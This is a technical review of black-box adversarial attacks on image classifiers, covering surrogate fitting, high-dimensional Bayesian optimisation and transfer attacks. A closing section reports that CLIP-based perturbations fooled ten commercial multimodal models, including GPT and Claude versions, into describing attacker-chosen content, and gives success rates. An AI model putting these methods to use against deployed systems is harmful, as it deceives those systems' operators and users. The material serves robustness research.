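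An attacker who maximises a surrogate needs its maximum error to be small, as well as its average error. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that ReLU networks fitted by least squares can achieve the best possible rate for average error while their worst-case maximum error falls no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)), however smooth f is. For d = 100, this factor is still 0.93 after 1,000 samples. Networks with smooth activation functions can do better because they can use f's compositional structure to reduce the maximum error as well as the average.

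Another approach is to train a separate small network for each point of interest, using only the samples nearest to it, as Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) did in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*. On a one-dimensional function with rapid oscillations at one end, this reduced the median squared error from 0.023 to 0.003. For functions with α up to 1 on a low-dimensional surface, they proved that such a fit attains the rate set by the surface's dimension at each point, up to logarithmic factors. An attacker similarly needs accuracy only around one image.

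It is uncertain whether a real classifier's f has the required structure. Convolutional networks build their output from small patches, which looks like composition, but the architecture alone does not ensure that structure. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) considers functions computed by infinitely wide convolutional networks with random weights. No method can learn these functions with error that falls faster than n^(−3/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the full input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, a thousand samples reduce this bound by less than 1%. Training may produce simpler functions than random weights do.

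### The dimension of natural images

Structure in the inputs can help even when f itself has none. Almost every random grid of pixels looks like noise, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. If photographs lie on a surface with d* dimensions, the rate of a method that only has to predict f for photographs can depend on d* instead of d.

Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, showed that averaging over nearest neighbours achieves this without being given the surface or its dimension. For functions of limited steepness, the squared error from n samples is of order n^(−2/(2+d*)), where d* is the dimension of the data near the point in question. The method adapts because samples on a low-dimensional surface are closer together than samples spread throughout the space.

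The number of pixels can still matter through the constants. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a similar guarantee for all points of the surface at once, but it requires averaging over at least 256 × D neighbours times two logarithmic factors, where D is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is more than 780,000 neighbours.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates d* for real datasets from the distances between images. On a surface with d* dimensions, the number of images within a distance r of a given image grows like r^d*. The twentieth-nearest image is therefore about twice as far away as the tenth if d* = 1, but only about 3.5% farther if d* = 20, so d* can be estimated from the measured distances.

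| Dataset | Input values per image | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

The ranges come from varying the number of neighbours from 3 to 20. The estimator assumes that images are evenly spread within small neighbourhoods, which may not be true of photographs. To check the estimator, Pope's team generated dog pictures with a network that had only ten free inputs, and the estimates came out close to ten.

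Classifiers trained to distinguish two breeds in generated pictures needed more examples when the generator had more free inputs, but enlarging the pictures made little difference. On real datasets, the number of examples needed roughly increased with the estimated dimension, with exceptions at small sample sizes.

Even these low dimensions are too high for an attacker to cover with queries. Under the earlier assumptions, estimating f to within 0.1 on a d*-dimensional cube takes 5^d* samples, which is 1.2 billion for d* = 13 and about 10^18 for d* = 26. With exact answers and α = 2, a thousand samples reduce the rate to 0.35 for d* = 13 and 0.59 for d* = 26. For d* = 43, the upper estimate for ImageNet, even 1.2 million samples would reduce it only to 0.52, yet networks trained on that many photographs classify well. Low intrinsic dimension therefore probably explains only part of their success.

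### Adversarial images may leave the surface

The main objection to using these estimates for attacks is that they describe where photographs lie, while the attacker searches the perturbation ball, which has as many dimensions as the image has input values. A surrogate could be accurate on every photograph and badly wrong on an image that differs from a photograph by a few thousandths of the brightness range.

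Kpotufe's theorem bounds the prediction error at a point only when there is enough data around it, and the bound depends on the distance to the nearest samples. At n = 1,000, the rule for choosing the number of neighbours has a guarantee only if a neighbourhood containing more than 60% of the data is low-dimensional. An image altered with independent noise in every pixel has no nearby photographs with similar noise, so photographs provide little information about how f responds to it.

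Nagler and Langer's version of the argument for data near a surface, rather than exactly on it, works only at a coarse scale. If every point can move by δ in each coordinate, the thickened surface has full dimension, though it still looks low-dimensional when covered with cubes that extend at least 3δ in each direction. For δ = 8/255, 3δ is about 0.094. A single such cube contains the whole perturbation ball, so the result gives no information about differences within the ball.

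The attacks provide some evidence against the objection. Moraffah and Liu trained their generator to produce realistic images, and most of the attacks that used it succeeded. Many adversarial examples may therefore lie on a surface that a generator can learn. However, they also trained the generator to find such examples, partly using the target model's outputs, so the surface it learned may not be the one on which natural photographs lie.

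Average accuracy off the surface is not enough. In *PRBench*, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was nearly always right at random points close to a photograph but wrong at the points an attacker looks for.

The objection applies most strongly to predicting a surrogate's accuracy during an attack from its accuracy on photographs. It matters less for a statistical surrogate fitted to altered images, because the attacker chooses those images. If all the queries vary only k numbers, the surrogate has to learn a function of k variables, regardless of the surface on which photographs lie.

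### Searching fewer dimensions

Many attacks impose such a restriction. The simplest version draws noise on a coarse grid and enlarges it, so that neighbouring pixels change together. Shukla and colleagues did this with 972 numbers. Bandits, from 2018, divides its gradient estimate into tiles and gives every pixel in a tile the same value. AutoZOOM, published in 2019, uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The attacker searches over the compressed numbers, and the network expands each choice to a full-sized change.

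How much this helps depends on how much of the gradient survives. Suppose the restricted search has k dimensions and they contain a share s of the gradient's squared length. Measuring slopes along q random directions gives an expected squared cosine of

s × q/k

instead of q/d. The restriction helps if s is larger than k/d, which is only 0.65% for Shukla and colleagues' grid. If the grid captured 10% of the squared length, each query would be worth about 15 unrestricted ones. But the squared cosine could never exceed 10%. If f were close to linear, the attacker could reach at most 32% of the largest rise available for a change of the same Euclidean length. Should the target's margin be larger than that, the restriction would exclude every adversarial example, and further queries would be useless.

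*Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, by Zhou, Cui and colleagues, compares three attacks in a fairly controlled way, since they differ mainly in the directions they try. SimBA changes single input values, SimBA-DCT uses smooth waves, and the paper's own attack, EigenBA, takes its directions from a public network. EigenBA uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of slopes to find which small changes to the image most alter that network's internal features, and tries those first. The table gives the average number of queries over all images, including failures, followed by the success rate.

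| Untargeted attack on | Single inputs | Smooth waves | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,417, 98.9% | 933, 98.6% | 518, 98.6% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 3,533, 86.7% | 2,169, 93.5% | 1,356, 95.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 467, 99.5% | 436, 99.4% | 99, 99.8% |
| ResNet-50, WebVision | 1,672, 93.2% | 1,068, 95.7% | 861, 95.8% |

Smooth waves saved about a third of the queries on the larger images but very little on CIFAR-10, where the images are already small. Choosing these waves requires no knowledge of any network, so this saving comes from the choice of directions alone. The eigenvectors' additional saving also reflects what the public network had learned. EigenBA made somewhat larger changes than SimBA-DCT on the two ImageNet classifiers, so the query comparison there slightly favours EigenBA.

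Zhou and colleagues also damaged the public network to see when its directions stop being useful. They set a random share of the weights to zero in an exact copy of a CIFAR-10 target. With 70% of the weights left, EigenBA needed 195 queries on average, compared with 440 for smooth waves. With half left, it needed 700, and its success rate within the limit of 2,000 queries fell to 92.1%, compared with 99.8% for smooth waves.

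A mismatch between ordinary networks can have the same effect. WebVision's photographs are of different classes from ImageNet's. A simpler attack that used the ImageNet network's features one at a time succeeded on only 81.6% of images against the WebVision classifier, fewer than an attack that changed single inputs.

Coarse patterns can also discard useful information. They generally helped attacks without surrogate networks, including Bayesian optimisation. But in Xu and colleagues' untargeted tests with 2,000 queries, coarse patterns roughly doubled the average distance for the attack with two surrogates, though they nearly halved it for the attack with none. The coarse patterns may have increased the distance by removing fine detail from the surrogates' gradients.

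### When the attacker knows the formula

If the attacker knows a network's exact form, the problem becomes parametric, because only the weights are unknown. Each exact answer to a query gives an equation the weights must satisfy. As a rough guide, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of weights, rather than exponentially with the number of inputs.

For most image classifiers, this is still far too many queries. If f is a general quadratic function of a CIFAR-10 image, it has about 4.7 million coefficients. Schmidt-Hieber mentions AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with 60 million weights. Each query returns 999 independent probabilities, so by this count the attacker needs at least 60,000 queries. Solving the resulting equations could also be extremely difficult.

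The number becomes manageable if most of the weights are already known. Suppose a target combines 512 features from a public network in a new final layer. The logarithm of each class's probability relative to a reference class is then a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. That leaves 513 unknown numbers per class, and 513 suitable queries determine them for all classes at once. This count assumes the target uses exactly the public network's features. Small differences would leave an error that these queries could not correct.

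## Whether surrogates succeed by fitting the function or by searching locally

Many attacks restrict the search to fewer dimensions, which long seemed unavoidable with a Gaussian process. The usual advice was not to use Bayesian optimisation with more than 15 or 20 variables. Yet Cheng and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to fool ImageNet classifiers on most full-sized images, even without a surrogate network. Given the limits on estimation, it is unclear what the Gaussian process contributed. Researchers have studied the same question in engineering and robot-control problems.

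### Length scales that grow with the dimension

Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi cast doubt on this advice in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024). They argued that the difficulty came from what the model assumed about f, not from the number of variables. Two random points in the unit cube are about √(d/6) apart, so a squared-exponential covariance function with a length scale of 0.5 gives them a correlation of about exp(−d/3), which is only 0.0003 in 24 dimensions. Under this model, the values of f at even 5,000 evenly spread points in 24 dimensions are practically independent, so knowing one hardly helps to predict another.

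Their remedy was a prior that makes the expected length scale proportional to √d. If the length scale is 0.5 × √d, the values of f at two random points have a correlation of about 0.72 in any dimension. The model then assumes that f varies more slowly along each variable when there are more variables. With this change, the standard method beat specialised ones on many real-world tasks, some with thousands of variables.

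Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, using eleven benchmarks with 30 to 388 variables. A standard Gaussian process with a Matérn covariance function was the best or nearly the best method on all of them, but one with a squared-exponential covariance function often did badly.

They traced the difference to how software fits the length scale. It starts from a default value and follows the gradient of the likelihood, which measures how probable the answers are under the model. If the default is far too short, the samples are all uncorrelated and stay uncorrelated when the length scale increases slightly. The likelihood therefore hardly changes, and the fitting stops at the default.

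Let ρ be the distance between two samples divided by the length scale. For the squared-exponential function, which Xu and colleagues write as exp(−ρ²), the gradient contains the factor

ρ² × exp(−ρ²)

This falls below the rounding precision of ordinary computer arithmetic once ρ exceeds 6.58. For the Matérn-5/2 function, exp(−√5 ρ) replaces exp(−ρ²), and the threshold is 21.98. With a starting length scale of 1, typical distances exceed the first threshold at about 260 dimensions and the second at about 2,900, slightly fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. In a test with 500 samples, squared-exponential models with a starting length scale of 1 failed to train from 400 dimensions upwards, while Matérn models still trained at 600, the largest number tested.

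Papenmeier and colleagues measured vanishing gradients on functions with a known length scale of 0.5. They started fits from various length scales and recorded the largest gradient in the first 50 steps. A gradient counted as vanished if 500 steps would move the length scale by at most 0.00006. In 1,000 dimensions with ten samples, a fit that started from 0.69 never moved. A prior favouring long length scales did move it, but with only one sample, the fit went to the prior's most probable value. Such a model can be useful without having learned its length scale from the data.

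### How an uninformed model searches near its best point

Hvarfner and colleagues also showed that a Gaussian process that knows almost nothing about f can still direct a sensible search. Suppose all the queries so far are uncorrelated and the best answer is above the prior mean by s standard deviations. If the next query maximises expected improvement and is correlated with at most one earlier query, its correlation ρ* with the best one satisfies

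ρ* × √((1 + ρ*)/(1 − ρ*)) ≥ s

For s = 1, ρ* must be at least 0.54. With a squared-exponential function and a length scale of 0.5, this puts the next query within about 0.56 of the best one, while random CIFAR-sized images are about 22.6 apart. The search stays local because the model gives no basis for choosing one distant point over another.

In practice, the optimiser may not find this nearby point, because it can get stuck where expected improvement is flat. A common solution is to start some of the optimiser's runs from altered copies of the best queries. Each variable changes with probability 20/d, so about 20 change on average. For a CIFAR-10 image, that would leave more than 99% of the inputs unchanged.

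To measure how widely a method searches, Papenmeier and colleagues computed the length of the shortest route through all its queries, as in the travelling salesperson problem. In 100 dimensions with a very short length scale, the search was local when the optimiser started from altered copies of earlier queries and random otherwise. They concluded that success at around 1,000 dimensions comes from local search rather than a well-fitted surrogate.

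Their benchmark results support this only in part. They compared four versions of Bayesian optimisation that differed in how they set the length scale and whether they used altered copies. On Humanoid, a robot-control task with 6,392 variables, the more local a version was, the better it did. On Ant, a similar task with 888 variables, the second least local version came first and the most local came third. Ant may be a poor test, however. *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Yun, Shin and colleagues, 2026) left it out because it can easily be exploited with random starting points.

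Searching a small region also requires a suitable length scale. Tang and Paulson (2026), in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, studied TuRBO, a method that searches a small cube around the best point and resizes it during the search. Random points in a cube with edge L are about L√(d/6) apart, so they too become uncorrelated in high dimensions. Making the expected length scale proportional to L√d improved TuRBO on every problem in the main tests, which had 50 to 100 variables. Scaling it with √d alone did not help, probably because the model then became too smooth for a small cube.

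The perturbation ball is also a small cube. For ε = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, its side length L is 0.063, but two random points in it are about 1.4 apart. With a length scale of 0.5, their correlation is only about 0.02, so an attacker who relies on the ball being small could still end up with an uninformative model.

### Linear models do nearly as well

If smoothness helps, a linear function is the extreme case. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual Gaussian process with Bayesian linear regression, which models f as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. On Humanoid, the linear model has 6,393 coefficients, too many for 1,000 answers to determine.

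An ordinary linear model did very badly on many tasks. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the centre of the search space, and its prediction keeps rising in any uphill direction. The next query therefore always lies on the boundary, often in a corner with every variable at its limit. Doumont and colleagues avoided this by first mapping each input onto a sphere:

P(z) = (2z, |z|² − 1) / (|z|² + 1)

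Here z is the rescaled input, and the mapping adds one coordinate. All points on the sphere are equally far from its centre, so a query no longer becomes more attractive just because it is farther out. In high dimensions, most random inputs have |z| close to 1 after rescaling. The mapping barely moves them, so the model is still almost linear over most of the space.

With this change, the linear model matched the best methods on six tasks with 60 to 6,392 variables and 1,000 evaluations each. Adding polynomial terms up to the fifth order made almost no difference.

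To test whether this success came from good predictions, Doumont and colleagues fitted three models to 400 points spread evenly over the search space and predicted f at 100 others. The ordinary and sphere-mapped linear models made similar errors, and a squared-exponential Gaussian process was generally more accurate. They then fitted the same models to 400 points from an optimisation run and predicted f at the next 100 points the run chose. This time all three were about equally accurate.

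The Gaussian process's extra flexibility therefore improved predictions at random points but not at the points the search visited, possibly because those points lie close together, where a curved function looks nearly straight. But all the points in that run were chosen using the sphere-mapped linear model, so the test does not show how the models compare on points chosen using a Gaussian process. Accurate prediction was also not enough for good optimisation, since the ordinary linear model predicted the visited points as well as the other models did, yet the search went badly when that model was used to choose the points.

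The linear model did less well in tests by Yun and colleagues. They had a language model propose new covariance functions during each run, and used whichever best predicted each evaluation's result from the other results. The table shows the best result of each run, averaged over four runs of 1,000 evaluations.

| Task | Variables | Better result | Squared-exponential | Sphere-mapped linear | Newly proposed functions |
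|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover (path planning) | 100 | Higher | 3.55 | 4.10 | 4.35 |
| Mopta08 (car design) | 124 | Lower | 217.8 | 246.8 | 216.8 |
| Lasso-DNA (regression tuning) | 180 | Lower | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.286 |
| SVM (classifier tuning) | 388 | Lower | 0.061 | 0.112 | 0.056 |
| Humanoid (robot control) | 6,392 | Higher | 503 | 638 | 763 |

The newly proposed covariance functions had an average rank of 1.2 among 17 methods, compared with 6.6 for the squared-exponential function and 8.2 for the linear model. Some of the successful functions distort the inputs or treat different parts of the space differently, which standard ones do not. Results also got worse when Yun and colleagues chose among the functions by likelihood instead of by how well each predicted left-out answers. The choice of model still matters, even if no model is accurate over the whole space.

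### Locality, smoothness or easy benchmarks

Local search could explain why such different models perform similarly, but it does not always help. Papenmeier and colleagues compared three methods on 100-variable test functions. The most local method did best on Schwefel, which has many separate peaks and valleys, and worst on Griewank, which is roughly bowl-shaped, so a method that searches widely can find its overall trend.

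Another explanation is that the benchmark functions are smooth. In Papenmeier and colleagues' tests, the version with Hvarfner's prior usually started near the prior's most probable length scale, then moved to a longer one on every task except Humanoid. The data therefore favoured even smoother functions than the prior did. When f is not smooth, the method can fail even in two dimensions. With a true length scale of 0.025, 100 queries clustered around a lower peak and missed the highest one, even though the model used the correct length scale.

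The benchmarks may also have few important variables. Papenmeier and colleagues counted a variable as secondary if more than half of the best points found on Mopta08 or Lasso-DNA had it at one end of its range. Only about 31 of 124 variables on Mopta08 and 69 of 180 on Lasso-DNA were dominant. However, a variable whose best value is at the end of its range may be important but easy to set. They report that randomising the secondary variables did little harm, but in their table this gave worse results than randomising the dominant ones. The evidence that most variables hardly matter is therefore unclear for Mopta08. Lasso-DNA and SVM were already known to depend mainly on a subset of their dimensions.

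*Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) provides the best evidence that fit also matters. A Gaussian process usually has a separate length scale for each variable, so it can learn which variables matter. Tang and colleagues used one length scale for all variables and left the rest of the method unchanged.

They tested both versions on functions of 100 variables in which every variable had its own length scale, so the assumption of a shared length scale was false by design. The version with a shared length scale still found better optima, and in other tests on functions of this kind it predicted new points better. Separate length scales did better only when the true ones could differ by a factor of up to 199.

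A Gaussian process's likelihood depends on its length scales only through the distances between pairs of samples, and n samples have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten samples have 45 pairs, so with more than 45 variables, some changes to the length scales don't affect the likelihood. For a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker needs at least 79 queries to have as many pairs as inputs, and many successful attacks use fewer. Discovering which pixels matter is therefore unlikely to be how a Gaussian process succeeds in these shorter attacks.

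### What carries over to attacks

None of these benchmarks is an attack. Their variables are things like controller settings, and the aim is to get as close as possible to the best value, whereas an attack only needs to pass a threshold. Some of the conclusions could reverse for attacks. If f is nearly linear inside the perturbation ball, its highest point is a corner, where every input has changed by the full ε. A linear model does badly on the robot and tuning tasks when it always queries corners, but querying them could be an advantage in an attack.

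The general lesson about default settings probably carries over. A Gaussian-process attack that fails on full-sized images may have started from a length scale that was too short, so its failure is not good evidence that the number of inputs makes the method unusable. A successful attack also doesn't show that the surrogate learned f, since searching near the best query can work well even with an almost uninformed model.

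Direct tests on attacks favour local search that uses the target's answers. The slope-based attacks by Suwandi and Yin were on average 5.4 times faster than the methods they were compared with. Estimating a slope is still a form of fitting, though only around one image. The attack by Cheng and colleagues, when tested on ImageNet, also depended heavily on the target's answers, whereas many of the early successes by Shukla and colleagues came before the surrogate could have learned much.

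Local search could also get stuck at a poor local optimum. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, argue that attack objectives have many local optima, so optimizing them requires global methods. They increased one random pixel value at a time, keeping changes that did not lower the objective, until the classifier made a mistake. They then reduced each change as far as possible while preserving the mistake. Repeating this with different random choices produced different adversarial images.

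But the same would happen if f were linear, with no separate peaks. The boundary between two labels would then be flat, and each run would reach it at a different place, depending on which pixels it changed. The experiment does show that an image can have many adversarial examples, which makes local search more promising for an attacker who needs only one.

A version of the prediction test by Doumont and colleagues could help separate the explanations. Researchers would fit several models to the early queries of an attack, compare their predictions for the later ones, and then use each model to choose queries within the same small region. None of these studies has run such a test on an attack objective.

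## How closely a surrogate network matches its target

A surrogate network obtained elsewhere helps an attacker only if it resembles the target, which the attacker cannot inspect. An image that fools a similar surrogate will often fool the target too, even if the attacker has never queried the target, but a dissimilar surrogate's gradient is no better than a random direction. P-BO gave its surrogates weights of about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet, which suggests that the resemblance varies a great deal.

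### How much of the gain carries over

Suppose f is close to linear near the original image, with gradient g, and let ĝ be the surrogate's gradient there. An attacker who moves the image a distance r along ĝ raises f by about

r × |g| × cos(g, ĝ)

A white-box attacker would move along g itself and gain r × |g|, so the cosine is the share of the white-box gain that transfers. The attack succeeds if the gain exceeds the target's margin, which requires a cosine of at least

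margin / (r × |g|)

In the earlier example with probabilities of 60% and 30%, the margin is 0.69. If a step along g would raise f by 10, a cosine of 0.07 is enough to close it. Two networks can therefore share adversarial examples even when the cosine is close to zero.

When the limit applies to each input separately, the attacker moves every input by ε according to the sign of the surrogate's slope. If the target's slopes are all equal in size and a share p of the signs agree, the attacker achieves a fraction 2p − 1 of the white-box gain, which is a fifth at 60% agreement.

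Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this kind of linear approximation to bound the success of a transfer attack. Success depends on both the angle between the gradients and the size of the target's gradient. When the target's gradient is large, an attack can succeed with less similarity between the two. They add that the loss of a complex surrogate can have many small peaks that depend on its training data, and an image found by climbing one of them may not fool even the same kind of network trained on other data. In their tests on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, attacks from simpler surrogates usually transferred better.

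### Why separate networks have similar gradients

The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients predicts whether an attack will transfer, but doesn't explain why two separately trained networks agree. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) first measured how much they share. If a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the gain from moving along the gradient, then by Pythagoras' theorem up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each provide it, or 25 directions for α = 0.2.

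An average of 44 perpendicular directions per image were found to fool a fully connected digit classifier, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. With two convolutional networks, only 15 directions fooled the first, and 2 of these also fooled the second. The permitted change to each image was large, typically about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image must move before its label changes. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's decision boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. An attacker who goes somewhat past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second too. The boundaries were also close in random directions, and even when one model was a neural network and the other a logistic regression.

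The networks agree partly because they learn from similar data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot interpret and tiny changes can destroy. If two networks learn the same pattern, an attacker who alters it will fool both. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that these features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones.

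This account predicts that transfer depends on the data. Tramèr and colleagues found some support for this when they built a version of the digit dataset on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers. Two models can therefore both be vulnerable to attack without sharing adversarial examples.

A surrogate needs to match how its target responds to pixels, but the two networks do not have to work alike internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared perturbations of the image with perturbations of a classifier's internal activations. The image perturbations transferred between classifiers, but the activation perturbations showed little or no transfer, except occasionally in the first layer.

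### Any wrong label or a particular one

In 2016, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reported the first large study of transfer on ImageNet-scale networks. Untargeted examples transferred readily, but targeted examples made with existing methods seldom led the target model to output the attacker's chosen label. Attacking several surrogates at once made targeted transfer much more successful.

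A targeted attack needs the surrogate and the target to agree on where a particular class lies, as well as on how to leave the original class. If the surrogate classifies an altered image of a dog as a cat and the target classifies it as a fox, an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack aimed at "cat" has failed.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and tests many of them under the same conditions. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 per input and, in most cases, a ResNet-50 surrogate. The table gives average success rates for five attacks that were run in both untargeted and targeted form. The targets were three convolutional networks and four transformers, none of them the surrogate.

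| Attack | Untargeted, convolutional | Untargeted, transformers | Targeted, convolutional | Targeted, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 89% | 72% | 17% | 14% |
| DeCoWA | 97% | 70% | 19% | 31% |
| BSR | 94% | 77% | 23% | 30% |
| OPS | 99% | 95% | 24% | 23% |
| L2T | 93% | 80% | 83% | 74% |

For four of the five attacks, the targeted success rate was less than half the untargeted rate. This gap is not inherent, since L2T, an untargeted method, outperformed every attack in the benchmark designed for targeted use. However, L2T's targeted success rate was 0.2% against a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

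The benchmark also shows that transfer rates depend heavily on the attack. An attack that simply takes repeated steps along the surrogate's gradient fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but the other seven networks on only 20%. OPS, with the same surrogate architecture and targets, fooled the seven on 96%. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't show that two networks are dissimilar, because the attack may have exploited peculiarities of the surrogate instead of what the networks share.

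Changing the surrogate can have a similar effect. The DRA method retrains the ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data more closely. This raised the average over the seven networks to 88%, compared with 34% for a standard attack on an ordinary ResNet-50. We would expect this if transfer comes from patterns in the data. *BlackboxBench* (2023), an earlier benchmark, also found that tuning the surrogate greatly narrowed the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks.

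### How unequal tests inflated earlier claims

Wang and colleagues found that several attacks published as improvements did worse than older ones under equal conditions. The established VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7% across all the models, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Some studies had compared their method only with weaker types of attack, and others had tested images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files cannot store. The choice of pretrained weights also affects results, since newer versions of ResNet are more robust than older ones.

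The benchmark's averages include success rates on the surrogate itself, which can inflate them. For example, the targeted attack SU averages 10.8% when the 100% success rate on the surrogate is included, and 3.4% when it is not.

The untargeted success rates against defended networks also look inflated. The benchmark's formula counts every wrong label as a success, and most attacks, including the weakest, scored about 40% to 50% against the adversarially trained network. Many of these successes are probably images the network would have mislabelled without an attack.

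### Robust networks as surrogates

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, makes the network harder to attack directly. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether it also makes the network a better surrogate. They trained 36 architectures this way and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. To test transfer, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They altered 2,000 ImageNet images by up to 16/255 per input, without querying the targets.

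The table shows the targets' average accuracy. A lower number means a more successful attack.

| Targets | Unaltered images | Ordinary surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

The robust surrogates were somewhat better against ordinary targets and far better against robust ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that people would recognise, such as an ostrich's head and legs, instead of fine texture, and that different networks are more likely to share such features. They illustrate this with a few maps of the pixels that influenced each network, which are weak evidence for a general explanation.

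These networks also had limited robustness, because they were trained only against changes of up to 2/255, an eighth of what the attack allowed. This may help explain why Cheng and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where a robust surrogate was much less useful than an ordinary one against ordinary targets. A little robustness may remove a network's peculiarities, but a lot may make it too different from ordinary targets. Neither study tested this directly.

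### Shared training data and architecture

The main objection to these results is that laboratory surrogates have an unrealistic advantage. In the ImageNet tests, the surrogate and the targets usually learned the same thousand classes from the same photographs. Awad and colleagues also used the same adversarial training method for their robust surrogates and robust targets, so the 13.2% may partly reflect that shared method. An attacker facing a commercial system cannot count on either advantage. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that targeted attacks are also sensitive to training settings that separate systems are unlikely to share.

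Architecture matters. The next table gives the accuracy of some ordinary targets in *Defense That Attacks*. DenseNet and EfficientNet are families of convolutional networks, and ViT is a transformer.

| Surrogate and target | Unaltered images | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | 74.8% | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 76.2% | 14.4% | 22.9% |
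| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 83.8% | 33.9% | 39.5% |
| DenseNet-121 to ViT-Base | 83.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% |
| ViT-Tiny to DenseNet-201 | 74.8% | 34.3% | 24.5% |

An ordinary surrogate worked best when it came from the target's own architecture family, but the robust surrogate did better when the families differed. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture therefore has reason to choose a robust surrogate, though even ordinary surrogates caused many errors in targets from other families.

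Attacks can also transfer well from transformers to convolutional networks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the ATT attack with a ViT surrogate succeeded on 70% of images against four convolutional networks and 75% against three other transformers. The convolutional networks may have been easier to fool, which would offset their lower similarity to the surrogate.

Evidence on differences in training data is more limited and mixed. Subspace Attack worked without shared training images, but one of the attacks Zhou and colleagues tested did poorly when the surrogate and the target were trained on different classes. We can't infer from either result how similar a public network is to a commercial one.

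### Transfer to commercial multimodal models

Commercial models that read both pictures and text are a harder test, since their makers disclose little about their data or architecture. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used public versions of CLIP, a picture-and-text model, to alter images in an attempt to make other models describe a different picture chosen beforehand. They queried the target models only to measure the results.

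With three CLIP surrogates, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models. Rates ranged from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3, with 77.2% for GPT-5.4 and 81.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This kind of transfer also works on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, for which Zhao and colleagues reported rates of 60% to 97%.

Nie and colleagues also varied the number of surrogates in tests on six of the models. The average success rate was 60.0% with one surrogate, 70.3% and 74.9% in two other tests with fewer than three, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. The fourth surrogate, which had the same architecture as one of the first three but different training data, added less than one percentage point. The first three may already have covered most of what the CLIP models share with these targets.

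Success has a looser meaning here than in the ImageNet tests. The target model describes both the altered image and the chosen picture, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with any score above 0.5 counting as a success. The rating instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject with missing details or a different perspective. In one example, the attack altered a picture of a motorboat to match one of sheep in a field, and many models described sheep in a truck or trailer instead.

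Success rates fell as the thresholds got stricter, and for many models they were close to zero at the strictest. The attack therefore transfers the main subject of a picture more reliably than its details. It also needs a fairly large perturbation. The 81.4% average is for changes of up to 16/255. At 8/255, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, the rate was 47.7%.

High transfer rates are stronger evidence that models are similar than low rates are that they differ. Two older attacks used the same three surrogates but averaged only 36.2% and 44.0% on the ten commercial models. The models' similarity to CLIP was the same in each case, so the older attacks' rates understated the similarity that a more effective attack revealed.

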